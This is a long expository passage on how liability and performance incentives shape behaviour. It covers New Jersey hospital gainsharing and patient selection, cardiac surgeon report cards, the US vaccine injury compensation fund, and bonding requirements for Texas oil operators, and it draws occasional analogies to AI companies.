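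Alexander used state records of about 1.2 million non-surgical and 530,000 surgical admissions of Medicare patients between 2006 and 2013. Hospitals had volunteered for the program, so they might have attracted unusual doctors. To deal with this, she in effect compared each doctor with himself or herself, asking how the doctor's patients at a participating hospital changed once bonuses began, relative to the same doctor's patients elsewhere. The regression is

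*outcome = β·policy + patient characteristics + doctor effect + hospital effect + quarter effect*,

where *policy* is 1 for an admission to a hospital that was paying bonuses at the time and 0 for any other. The doctor effect absorbs whatever is constant about a doctor, such as a habit of ordering many scans, and *β* is the change that came with the bonuses.

She also needed a measure of patients' health that doctors might know but the bonus formula left out. She scored each patient on the Charlson index, which adds up chronic illnesses weighted by how strongly they predict death, and counted only illnesses recorded at earlier hospital visits. Once bonuses began, the average score of non-surgical patients at participating hospitals fell by 0.09 from about 2.67. The drop was the same size when she compared only patients with the same diagnosis and severity, so doctors were picking healthier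 patients within the categories meant to prevent this.

They did it by changing which patients they admitted and which hospital they sent them to. A doctor can't send an emergency patient to another hospital, yet the emergency patients whom doctors admitted also became healthier, by 0.07 to 0.08 points, so some doctors must have changed their decisions about who needed to be admitted. For diagnoses that nearly always lead to admission, doctors can choose only the hospital. Non-emergency patients with these diagnoses became healthier by 0.10 to 0.13 points, though these estimates are less precise. Surgical patients changed little. Surgeons follow stricter protocols and admit nearly everyone with many of the diagnoses they treat, so they had less to decide.

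Among patients of similar health, costs rose by $335 for non-surgical admissions and $880 for surgical ones, but neither change was statistically significant. Length of stay and the use of CT and MRI scans also did not change significantly. Doctors who worked at only one hospital, and so could not sort patients between hospitals, did not cut costs either.

The same-doctor comparison would miss any doctor who became thriftier everywhere, so Alexander also ranked doctors by the share of their patients treated at participating hospitals before the program. If the bonuses had made doctors thriftier, those with the largest share should have saved the most. Instead, their average cost per patient rose, by about $268 for a doctor who had worked only at participating hospitals.

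Sending a healthy patient to one hospital and a sick one to another probably did little harm, since both were admitted. The changes in who was admitted matter more. Doctors with many patients in the program did not admit more people overall, so if they admitted healthier ones, some sicker patients must have missed a hospital stay they would previously have had. The records can't show whether those patients needed it.

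### Where the 8 percent came from

The program nevertheless looked like a success. Insurance Journal's *New Jersey Hospitals Pioneer Cost-Cutting Model* (2013) quoted the hospital association's figure of 8 to 10 percent average savings compared with 2007. Becker's Hospital Review's *New Jersey hospitals save $113M with gainsharing project* reported total savings of nearly $113 million, of which just under $19 million went to doctors. An article published by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality reported savings of 8 percent per admission. Medicare approved a second round with 23 hospitals, which began in April 2013. The final report, Greenwald, Adamache and colleagues' *Evaluation of the Medicare Physician Hospital Collaboration Demonstration*, came out in September 2014, more than a year after that round began.

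The early evaluation compared costs at the participating hospitals before and after the program began. Alexander repeated that comparison for non-surgical patients, then improved it step by step.

| Comparison | Estimated change in cost per admission | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Participating hospitals, before and after | −$420 | $137 |
| Same, allowing for admissions at one hospital being alike | −$420 | $790 |
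| Also adjusting for patients' health | −$578 | $810 |
| Also including hospitals outside the program | +$588 | $548 |
| Also comparing each doctor with himself or herself | +$616 | $533 |

The saving in the first row is well within the range of chance after allowing for the grouping of patients by hospital. The row looks more precise than it is because the calculation counts 194,349 admissions as independent, but they came from only 11 hospitals, and whatever changes costs at a hospital changes them for many patients at once.

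Alexander argues that doctors' selection of patients misled the evaluators, but her table supports this less well than the rest of the paper does. Adjusting for patients' health made the apparent saving larger, and only the comparison with hospitals outside the program turned it into an increase in costs. The biggest mistake was looking only at participants while practice was changing everywhere, which would also have exaggerated the effect of bundled payments on discharges.

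Selection can produce false savings even in a study with a control group. Suppose two hospitals each treat one healthy patient, who costs 8,000 dollars, and one sick patient, who costs 12,000. Then one hospital starts paying bonuses, and doctors send it both healthy patients and send the other hospital both sick ones. The first hospital's average cost falls from 10,000 to 8,000, an apparent saving of 20 percent. The other's rises to 12,000, so a researcher who uses it as the control will credit the bonuses with a saving of 4,000 dollars per patient, or 40 percent, although total spending hasn't changed. A control group only helps if the patients whom doctors turn away don't end up in it, or if the researcher can measure how sick they are.

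### Public death rates for heart surgeons

Doctors may also select patients when no bonus is at stake. In December 1990, New York began publishing the death rates of patients who had bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. It published rates by hospital at first, and by individual surgeon from 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. The two states adjusted these "report cards" for how sick the patients had been, and hoped that patients would find better surgeons and that surgeons would try to improve.

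*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why a surgeon might turn away sick patients instead. First, the surgeon knows things about a patient that the risk adjustment leaves out, such as how advanced the patient's diabetes is. Second, a mediocre surgeon may prefer healthy patients because nearly anyone can operate on them successfully, so the difference in skill won't show in the score. Third, even if the adjustment is right on average, luck still has a large effect on the score. If a surgeon does 100 operations a year and expects 2 deaths, 2 more will double the published rate, and the surgeon may decide that operating on sick patients isn't worth the risk to his or her reputation.

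Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records to compare trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They followed about 970,000 people who had bypass surgery and about 1.77 million who went to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons choose whom to operate on but not who has a heart attack, so a change in how ill patients were among the first group but not the second would point to selection by surgeons. Bypass patients in the two states became 4 to 5 percent less ill relative to those elsewhere, judged by their hospital use in the year before admission, while heart attack patients did not become healthier.

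After the change, the share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13 percent, and the whole increase was among healthier patients. Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack, had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way of opening an artery. Their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4 percent, and their rate of second heart attacks rose by a little under half a point. Their death rate rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

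Some of the hoped-for benefits also appeared. Sicker heart attack patients in the two states increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues treat as a rough sign of better care. They still conclude that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the first few years, but caution that the long-run effect might differ if weak surgeons stopped performing the operation and others improved their skills.

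Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, is more hopeful about surgeons. A surgeon who cares only about income should respond to a score only to the extent that it wins or loses patients. Kolstad studied how surgeons responded to information in Pennsylvania's report cards that was new to them but didn't affect patient demand, such as learning that their results were worse than they had thought. He estimates that this response was four times as large as their response to the financial incentive, and attributes it to a desire to do the job well. According to Alexander, Kolstad also found little evidence that surgeons selected healthier patients.

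The two papers don't fully contradict each other, because a surgeon can improve and also avoid hard cases. Dranove and colleagues also combine Pennsylvania with New York, where report cards started earlier, and their measure of illness, past hospital spending, is crude. But only their study includes patients who might have had surgery and didn't, so it is better evidence of how report cards affected people with heart disease. They also cite more direct evidence of selection, a survey in which 63 percent of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards. Pride may have contributed to this, since surgeons who take pride in their published scores have a reason to protect them as well as a reason to practice.

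### Scores that leave out the people turned away

Harm can look like improvement, depending on which patients a study counts. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at people who had bypass surgery, as earlier studies of New York had done, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point after the report cards. Among all heart attack patients, deaths rose by 0.45 points, a change that was only marginally significant. Most bypass patients had not had a heart attack, so the two groups differ in other ways, but a shift in surgery toward healthier patients would produce this pattern.

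In an invented example, surgery halves the risk of death for 1,000 people with heart disease. The risk falls from 4 percent to 2 percent for the 800 low-risk patients, and from 20 percent to 10 percent for the 200 high-risk patients. If surgeons operate on everyone, 36 people die, and the published death rate is 3.6 percent. If they refuse the high-risk patients, 16 people die after surgery, and the published rate drops to 2 percent. But 40 of the refused patients also die, which raises total deaths from 36 to 56.

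Risk adjustment helps only to the extent that it includes what surgeons know about their patients' risk. If the formula used each patient's true risk, the predicted number of deaths among the 800 low-risk patients would be 16, and the surgeons would get no credit for refusing the others. If it used the average risk of 3.6 percent for every patient, the predicted number would be about 29, and the surgeons would seem to have prevented 13 deaths. Neither calculation includes the 40 people who died without surgery.

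Providers can therefore select patients most easily when they know more about risk than the risk adjustment captures, have somewhere else to send the patient, and are judged only on the patients they treat. New Jersey's doctors had all three advantages. Heart surgeons did not always have a good alternative to offer, which is partly why the consequences for sick patients were so much worse. There is less selection when providers have little choice of patient, as with surgery in New Jersey, but the results there show that this alone doesn't make care better or cheaper.

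Any safety statistic that covers only accepted cases has this weakness. A driverless-car operator can lower its crash rate by avoiding difficult roads, and an AI company can lower its rate of harmful answers by refusing more questions. Either might be right to do so, but we can't judge that from the rate alone. Liability has the same weakness because it normally doesn't cover harm to people a company turned away.

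Dranove and colleagues suggest scoring hospitals on everyone with an illness instead of everyone who had an operation. They found no robust sign of selection in California and Wisconsin, which had report cards of that kind, and heart failure readmissions there fell by 0.6 points relative to other states. This is weak evidence, because those report cards used cruder data, similar federal scores already existed, and California's only took effect in the last year of the study. The approach also requires listing everyone at risk. That is fairly easy for heart attacks, since most people who survive one go to a hospital, but it would be much harder to list the people who might have asked a chatbot for help.

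## Childhood vaccines and the no-fault compensation fund

A vaccine maker can't choose its patients the way a surgeon can, because it sells doses to doctors and health departments, and children who will react badly usually can't be identified in advance. When lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine multiplied in the early 1980s, the makers could do little except raise their prices or stop selling it. In 1986 Congress took most such cases out of the ordinary courts and set up a fund to compensate injured people, financed by a tax on each dose.

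### Suits, prices and makers

The DTP vaccine protected children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Parents blamed it for seizures, disabilities and developmental delays. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), DTP makers faced nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers withdrew from the market. When the third, Lederle Laboratories, had production problems in 1984, the vaccine ran short.

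The trade publication Medtech Insight reported that a DTP dose cost 12 cents in 1980 and $8.46 about a decade later, when the price included a federal tax. In 1984 the market price was $2.80. DTP suits that year claimed $1.3 billion in damages, more than 20 times the value of the year's sales, according to a passage quoted in Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019). That is more than $56 for each dose sold. Lederle estimated its own potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

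The makers had paid very little. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) reports a survey in which four makers had spent $2 million on settlements for all their vaccines over the previous decade, and about $1.8 million on legal defense. But 166 suits were pending in the spring of 1984, and claimants filed about 65 more over the next year. Some cases settled for around $1 million each. An Idaho jury awarded $1.1 million over a DTP injury, and a Kansas jury awarded $10 million, most of it punitive damages, to the parent of a child who had received the oral polio vaccine. Both verdicts were on appeal in 1985.

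A $1 million settlement would have used up all the revenue from about 357,000 doses at the 1984 price, or from more than 8 million doses at the 1980 price. Makers could not know how many settlements to expect.

Manning (1996, *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty*) estimates that by 1985 the change in liability had reduced the number of children properly immunized with the DTP and polio vaccines by about 1 million.

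### Why full liability fits vaccines badly

In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against Wyeth, another vaccine maker, over a Texas girl who developed polio after receiving its oral vaccine at a county clinic. Judge Wisdom wrote that a strong argument existed for treating such rare injuries as a cost of doing business, which the maker should bear and pass on in its prices. The taxi companies in Shavell's example do the same when they raise fares to cover injuries to pedestrians. But a child's vaccination also protects other people, whereas nearly all the benefit of a taxi ride goes to the passenger.

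Whooping cough killed about 4,000 Americans a year, most of them infants, before routine vaccination and about 12 a year afterwards. Parents who skip a dose because of its price may not consider the risk to a neighbor's baby. If a vaccine's price reflects all the harm it does but only part of the good, too few people will buy it. The same problem arises with AI that answers medical questions.

Some injuries also happen no matter how careful the maker is. The live virus in the oral polio vaccine occasionally caused polio. One doctor, describing the package leaflet, put the rate at no more than one in 3 million. American law normally excused makers of such "unavoidably unsafe" products if they gave a proper warning. Wyeth's leaflet warned of the risk, but the court held the company responsible because nobody at the clinic had passed the warning on. The National Research Council doubts that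 a warning would have changed the mother's decision, since polio was circulating in the area.

Often nobody can tell whether the vaccine caused the injury. In the Texas case, experts testified that the girl had probably caught a naturally occurring virus, but the jury blamed the vaccine. The 1976 swine flu program raised the problem on a much larger scale. The makers could not get insurance at a price they would accept, and they refused to supply the vaccine until Congress made the federal government the defendant in their place. More than 45 million people then got the shot, and about one in 100,000 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

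People also get Guillain-Barré without being vaccinated, and no examination can show whether a vaccine caused a particular case. Because studies showed a higher rate for ten weeks after vaccination, the government accepted liability whenever the illness began within that time and contested nearly all other claims. It paid about $73 million, or roughly $1.60 per person vaccinated. Judges awarded money outside the ten-week rule in only six cases. In one, a woman whose illness was diagnosed six months after her shot won $324,000, partly on a biochemist's theory that several other courts had rejected.

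The bill was therefore modest, but it isn't a reliable guide to what makers would have paid, because judges alone heard the swine flu cases. A maker would often have faced a jury, and possibly punitive damages.

### How the 1986 Act works

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act applies something like the ten-week rule to routine vaccines and funds it with a tax. The tax, which goes into a trust fund, is now 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined shot against measles, mumps and rubella carries $2.25 (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). The fund covers a vaccine only if the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women, the health secretary adds it to the program, and Congress taxes it.

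An injured person files a petition against the health secretary, not the vaccine's maker. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes the process in *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters*. Government staff review the medical records, and one of up to eight "special masters", who work much like judges, decides the claim. The petitioner doesn't have to show that anybody was at fault or that the vaccine was defective.

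The special master starts from the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If the petitioner's injury matches, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. A petitioner with any other injury must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it, using a medical theory, a logical sequence of events and suitable timing.

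Successful petitioners receive their medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The fund pays $250,000 for a death. It also pays lawyers' reasonable fees, even for losing claims that had a reasonable basis. Petitioners who accept an award give up the right to sue the vaccine's maker. Those who reject the decision, or who withdraw after 240 days without one, can still sue.

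The Act also limits what a petitioner can win in court. A maker that followed federal rules on warnings is usually safe from a claim that it failed to warn, and pays punitive damages only for misconduct such as fraud or breaking those rules. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP shot in 1992. After a special master rejected her parents' petition, they sued, arguing that Lederle should have sold a safer vaccine. In *Bruesewitz*, the court ruled against them by six votes to two, holding that the Act bars all claims that a maker should have used a different design. The remaining claims are mainly about badly made doses and inadequate warnings.

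### What followed

In March 1988 Lederle was still adding $2.62 to the price of each DTP dose for its own liability, on top of the new federal tax of $4.56, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. Together, $7.18 per dose went toward injuries and lawsuits. New suits against DTP suppliers fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989. By 1990 the price, including the tax, was 13 percent lower than in 1986, Pink Sheet reported, so the part that Lederle kept must have fallen much more.

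Vaccine sales grew quickly. Merck's vaccine revenue nearly doubled between 1989 and 1993, to $523 million, according to the *Report on the United States Vaccine Industry*. The fund now covers 16 vaccines, including ones against HPV, rotavirus and chickenpox that American children did not receive in 1986. The Act may have helped, but the newer vaccines also earned their makers much more than DTP did, which would have attracted investment under any liability rule.

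By August 2026 the fund had received about 30,100 petitions, compensated 13,310 and dismissed 13,360, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal agency that runs the program. It had paid about $5.0 billion to petitioners and $650 million to lawyers. HRSA says about one person receives compensation for every million doses distributed, but its figures for 2006 to 2024 (11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses) give about two. Roughly 60 percent of the awards were settlements in which the government had not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

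Although Congress designed the program for children, flu vaccines accounted for three-quarters of those awards. Adults filed about 94 percent of recent petitions (Pearlman, 2025, *Report from the Department of Justice*). The special masters are supposed to decide within 240 days but usually take two to three years, and more than 3,400 petitions were pending in September 2025.

Protecting makers from lawsuits doesn't guarantee that injured people get paid. People injured by COVID-19 vaccines must apply to a separate program for emergency products, whose makers have broader immunity. By June 2026 that program had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). That is under 2 percent, compared with about half for the vaccine fund. The claims may differ in strength, but the gap is so large that it probably also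 reflects how the two programs treat them.

### Lawsuits or thin margins

Companies had been leaving the vaccine business since about 1965, long before DTP suits became common. Eli Lilly stopped selling its whooping cough vaccine in 1975 and sold the rights after a federal review panel questioned whether it worked. According to the National Academies, major drug companies also devoted a shrinking share of their research budgets to biologics, which include vaccines, during the 1970s. Danzon and Pereira find that high fixed costs and competition on price and quality contributed to companies' exits from American vaccine markets.

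The market also stayed concentrated after the Act. In *Bruesewitz*, a quarter of a century later, the vaccine's maker said in its brief that most routine childhood vaccines had only one or two manufacturers. If lawsuits had been the main obstacle, more companies would probably have entered once the suits declined.

Still, lawsuits probably explain much of what happened to DTP in the 1980s. The timing fits, and lawsuits raised the price directly through Lederle's liability surcharge. Swine flu vaccine makers had also refused to supply their vaccine until they were protected from liability. Thin margins are part of the same explanation. A company that earns a few cents a dose has little to set against even a small chance of a large verdict, while a company with a profitable drug could face the same risk and keep selling it.

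### Who looks after safety

Like strict liability, the tax adds a cost for injuries to the price, so it affects the activity level. But two companies that make the same kind of vaccine pay the same tax even if one company's doses cause twice as many injuries. A company that makes its vaccine safer pays no less tax, so the tax does little to raise the care level.

The tax isn't a precise price for harm either. The fund held $4.70 billion in November 2025, enough for more than 22 years of payments at that year's rate. Either the tax raises more than enough to cover the harm vaccines cause, or the awards leave out much of that harm. The $250,000 limits suggest that the awards leave out at least some of it.

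Justice Sotomayor objected in *Bruesewitz* that the ruling left vaccine makers with "only carrots and no sticks" to improve their designs. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks that a vaccine is safe and effective, but it doesn't require the best design available, and no federal law requires makers to keep improving their designs. With so few makers, competition also puts little pressure on them. The majority answered that the FDA can revoke a license, that makers and doctors must report side effects, and that Congress had reasonably left difficult questions of epidemiology to experts instead of juries. Justice Breyer added that 99.8 percent of successful petitioners accept their awards, so design suits would come mostly from people whose claims the program had already rejected.

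The history of DTP gives some support to the majority. Lederle's vaccine won approval in 1948, and the company sold it until 1998. The threat of lawsuits had not led to its replacement by 1986, although few people sued before 1980. DTaP, a newer version that causes less pain and fever, replaced it while the Act was in force. However, the suits of the 1980s may have encouraged the research behind DTaP, and no similar country or product shows what would have happened without the Act.

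The loss of incentive may matter more for the people who give vaccines than for the companies that make them. The Act shields both, and in 2017 the health secretary added shoulder injuries from vaccination to the Table. A clinic whose staff inject carelessly doesn't pay for the resulting claims, although training staff should cost far less than redesigning a vaccine.

### Changes proposed in 2025 and 2026

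According to the Congressional Research Service, news reports have suggested that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, may try to add autism or encephalopathy (brain disease) to the Table. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. To change the Table, the secretary must consult an advisory commission, publish a proposal, hold a hearing and take public comments. Opponents can then challenge the change in court. Rules for the Table have changed with the administration before. In January 2021 the department issued a rule removing shoulder injuries, then rescinded it under the new administration.

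Covering autism could overwhelm the fund. In 1993, when most awards still went to children, the average was about $743,000. The current balance would cover roughly 6,300 awards of that size, far fewer than the number of American children diagnosed with autism each year. Congress would then have to raise the tax, cut the awards or find the money elsewhere.

In October 2026 the health department announced a new clinic at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Better monitoring could help fill the gap that Sotomayor described. But paying for reports will probably produce more of them whether or not injuries rise, so a higher count would be weak evidence that vaccines had become more dangerous.

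Congress could also relieve the backlog by allowing more than eight special masters. It could pass a law to bring COVID-19 vaccines into the fund, but this could greatly increase the number of petitions. By March 2026, people had filed almost 11,000 COVID-19 vaccine claims with the emergency program, more than eight times as many as the vaccine fund receives in a year.

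## Oil wells and firms that can go bankrupt

The drug companies that stopped making the whooping cough vaccine had other profitable businesses that a large verdict could have damaged. A firm with few assets has less reason to make dangerous work safer or to leave it, because it can't pay all the damages it may owe. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Many small oil and gas operators in Texas were judgment-proof until 2002, when the state began requiring every operator to put up a financial guarantee. About 15 percent of operators left the industry within a year, and pollution fell.

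### Acting as if the harm were smaller

A firm with assets of 10 that may cause harm of 100 can lose at most 10, so it acts as if the harm were 10. Shavell (1986) models this in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Let *x* be the cost of the firm's safety effort, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, *l* the harm and *y* the firm's assets. The best *x* for society minimizes *x + p(x)·l*. If *y* is less than *l*, a strictly liable, risk-neutral firm minimizes *x + p(x)·y* instead.

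Suppose an activity has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 100, and effort costing 2 would halve that chance. The effort is worth making because it reduces expected harm by 5. But it saves a firm with assets of 10 only 0.5, so the firm doesn't make it. The firm also does too much of the activity. If the activity earns 3, the firm carries on because it expects to lose only 1 to damages, although the activity costs society at least 7 in harm and effort.

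Negligence gives poor firms a stronger reason to be careful than strict liability does. A strictly liable firm with assets of 30 would save only 1.5 by making the effort. Under negligence it would save its whole expected payment of 3, because a careful firm owes nothing, so it would make the effort. Neither rule would get a firm with assets of 10 to make the effort. Large firms can have the same problem. An electric utility worth hundreds of millions could build a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage, and frontier AI developers may also be able to cause more harm than they could pay for.

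Liability can also move a dangerous activity to the firms least able to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose an oil well with the same accident risk as before would earn 8 for a large company and 6 for a small, less efficient one, before either pays for accidents or safety. The large company would spend 2 on safety, expect to pay 5 in damages and clear 1. The small company, with assets of 10, would spend nothing on safety, expect to lose 1 in damages and clear 5. If selling the well ends the large company's liability, both companies gain from a sale at any price between 1 and 5. Society's expected gain from the well falls from 1 to minus 4, because the small company earns only 6 from it and the expected harm is 10.

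### Making firms able to pay

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with 30,000 dollars who insures against harm of 100,000 dollars spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. Compulsory insurance makes him pay a premium that covers the full harm. Under that rule, the small company in the oil well example would have to pay a premium of 5 and make effort worth 2, so it would lose money on a well that earns it 6. The large company would then be the better owner.

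This works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and adjust the premium. Otherwise a fully insured firm gains nothing from taking care, and it may take less care than an uninsured firm with its own assets at stake. The insurance would still discourage firms from doing too much of the risky activity, because the premium would reflect the expected harm.

Governments can also require a minimum level of assets, but this may exclude firms that could afford to pay for the expected harm. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but, because accidents are rare, has expected losses of about 100,000 dollars. A rule requiring 2 million dollars in assets would keep out some firms willing to pay that 100,000. Insurance requirements can also shut out firms with few assets (Shavell, 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*).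 Safety regulation avoids this problem, but the regulator has to know which precautions are worthwhile, and a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

### The Texas bond requirement

Texas oil operators must plug a well when it stops producing, because an open well can leak methane or contaminate groundwater. If the operator goes bankrupt or disappears first, the well becomes an "orphan" and the state may have to plug it. A 1991 rule required only some operators to post a bond guaranteeing money for the work. In June 2001 the legislature extended the requirement to all operators. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers based premiums on an operator's finances and safety record, so careless operators had to pay more or operate more safely.

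Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the rule's staggered start to measure its effects. Each operator had to renew its license once a year, in a month assigned by the state's regulator, and from March 2002 nobody could renew without a bond. A firm due in February could therefore operate for another year under the old rules, while a similar firm due in March could not. Boomhower compared exits just before and after the change, and compared the output of firms that already needed a bond with that of firms that didn't yet.

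The requirement raised the share of firms leaving by 5 to 7 percentage points, from a base of roughly 10 percent. Boomhower's online appendix gives exit rates by size for firms already producing before 1997. Each year runs from March to the following February.

| Size of firm, by output | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
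| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

These were very small businesses. Firms in the smallest fifth earned less than about $27,000 a year from oil and gas, and those in the largest fifth earned more than $1 million. Exits did not jump in neighboring Louisiana that year, and using it as a comparison gives an effect of 7.5 points.

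Output fell by about 5 percent among the smallest four-fifths of firms once they needed a bond. The same comparison for the three years before and the three years after shows no clear drop. Among the smallest three-fifths of firms, 15.6 percent of leases went to a new operator in the year they first needed a bond, compared with 9 percent in nearby years. For their most productive leases, the rate rose from 3.9 to 12.8 percent.

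After the requirement took effect, far fewer firms left orphan wells behind when they went out of business, and the total number of wells they orphaned fell from about 16 a month to about 3. The number orphaned per lease fell by 65 percent, with each firm weighted by its number of leases. Violations of the state's water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69 percent per active drilling rig, or by 51 percent relative to Louisiana.

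The blowout figure is the weakest of these. Blowouts are rare, and Boomhower could not reliably match many of them to operators, so he used statewide totals. He also dates the fall in blowouts and violations from June 2001, when the legislature passed the law, nine months before any firm needed the new bond. Operators may have been improving their records before asking for a bond quote, but something else that changed at the same time could also explain the fall. Boomhower checked the state's other new oil rules from 2001 and 2002 and found mostly procedural changes, which seem unlikely to explain the results.

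### Why these exits look beneficial

Part of the improvement came from better practice, and part came from the operators with the worst environmental records leaving. In this case their exit probably helped, because most of the production moved to larger firms with better records and more to lose from an accident.

Some high-cost production stopped, but Boomhower argues that this production may have done society more harm than it was worth. He estimates the damage from one orphan well at about $120,000, nearly all of it from the risk of contaminated groundwater. That is more than four years' revenue for any firm in the smallest fifth. The estimate is rough at best because it depends on strong assumptions, including ones about how often orphan wells leak and how much households would pay to prevent leaks.

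Losing an operator's oil matters less, because buyers can get the same product elsewhere at the market price. The operator's revenue is therefore a reasonable measure of what its oil is worth to buyers. This makes withdrawal much easier to defend for oil wells than for vaccines, which protect people who don't buy them, or for knee replacements, where the patient may have no other hospital.

### Passing the risk down

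In other hazardous industries too, a firm without an effective guarantee may be unable to pay its fines. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, recount that both companies broke the law by releasing the pesticide into the James River, and that its dust lay all over the factory floor at Life Sciences. Federal regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 and never paid.

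Companies have the greatest opportunity to avoid paying for harm when injuries take years to appear. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) argue that companies then have an incentive to divest the dangerous stage of production to a smaller firm, which may no longer exist when workers fall ill. They studied the entry of small firms across the US economy between 1967 and 1980 and linked changes in liability rules to substantial changes in entry in risky sectors. This fits their account but doesn't prove it, because market forces can bring new firms into an industry after liability rises even if all of them can pay for the harm they cause.

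Alberini and Austin studied chemical spills in each state from 1987 to 1995. The number of states that made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up lesser waste sites rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt the rule, so a simple comparison makes it look ineffective or even harmful. After adjusting for this, they found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills. They also found signs that larger firms were leaving riskier processes to small ones. In a later version of the study, they concluded more cautiously that small firms may have specialized in riskier work, though their number did not necessarily grow.

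A large company can get similar protection without selling anything by putting the risky plant in a subsidiary. If the subsidiary can't pay for a cleanup, the parent usually doesn't have to. Until 1998, some federal appeals courts held the parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. The Supreme Court then ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that the parent was liable as an operator only if it had directly run the polluting facility.

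*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares plants in the regions where this ruling changed the law with plants elsewhere, including plants of the same parent company. Over the next five years, toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent at the affected plants. These plants made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes, while output and employment hardly moved. The increase in pollution was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, where a parent's protection from liability matters most.

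This is strong evidence for the first half of Shavell's prediction, that firms take less care when they won't bear the full cost. It doesn't support the second half, that they do more of the activity. Akey and Appel suggest this is because the costs of cleaning up and preventing ground pollution are often fixed, so lowering them doesn't make each extra unit cheaper to produce.

### Bonds that cover too little

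Texas still had more than 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, 37 percent more than a year earlier, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026). The legislature hasn't raised the size of the bonds since 1991. An operator with 99 wells can still post a single $50,000 bond, although plugging them all would cost roughly $2 million to $4 million. That operator can again escape most of the cost by going bankrupt.

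Bonds were too small in 2002 as well. Boomhower puts the cost of plugging and cleaning up a well at about $14,300, so a firm with ten wells could have left the state with $143,000 in costs and only a $25,000 bond to cover them. The bonds still had large effects, which suggests that many of the firms were close to failing, or that having to satisfy an insurer mattered more than the size of the bond.

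Low bonds also give owners a reason to sell old wells to firms that won't pay to plug them. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) followed hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent changed operators in a typical year, and wells with little left to produce tended to go to smaller companies. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) reports that among wells that had stopped producing, those sold were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later.

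Small companies may also buy old wells because they are better at extracting the last of the oil, and the wells sold to them were more likely to keep producing. The researchers adjusted for age, output and likely plugging costs, but sellers may know about problems that the records leave out. In Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage says the pattern of buyers and sellers fits both this explanation and sellers avoiding plugging costs. Skill at extracting oil doesn't explain the lower plugging rate as easily.

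Since January 2024, California has required a guarantee for the full cleanup cost before a low-producing well can be sold. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies fossil fuel finance, found that such sales fell sharply. The law stops the risk from moving to weaker firms, but it doesn't ensure that current owners will pay for the cleanup, because companies that keep their old wells don't have to add to their bonds.

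### Who takes over

When a firm leaves an activity because of liability, it therefore matters who takes over, whether they are more careful, and whether they can pay for the harm they cause. The Texas leases mostly went to operators that were more careful and better able to pay. Allied Chemical's pesticide production went to a company that polluted a river and was worth $32. If nobody takes over, it matters whether the activity's benefits, including those to people who weren't paying for it, exceeded its full cost.

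The same questions apply to AI. If a large company stopped offering a risky service, a start-up with few assets could sell the same service using a freely downloadable model.

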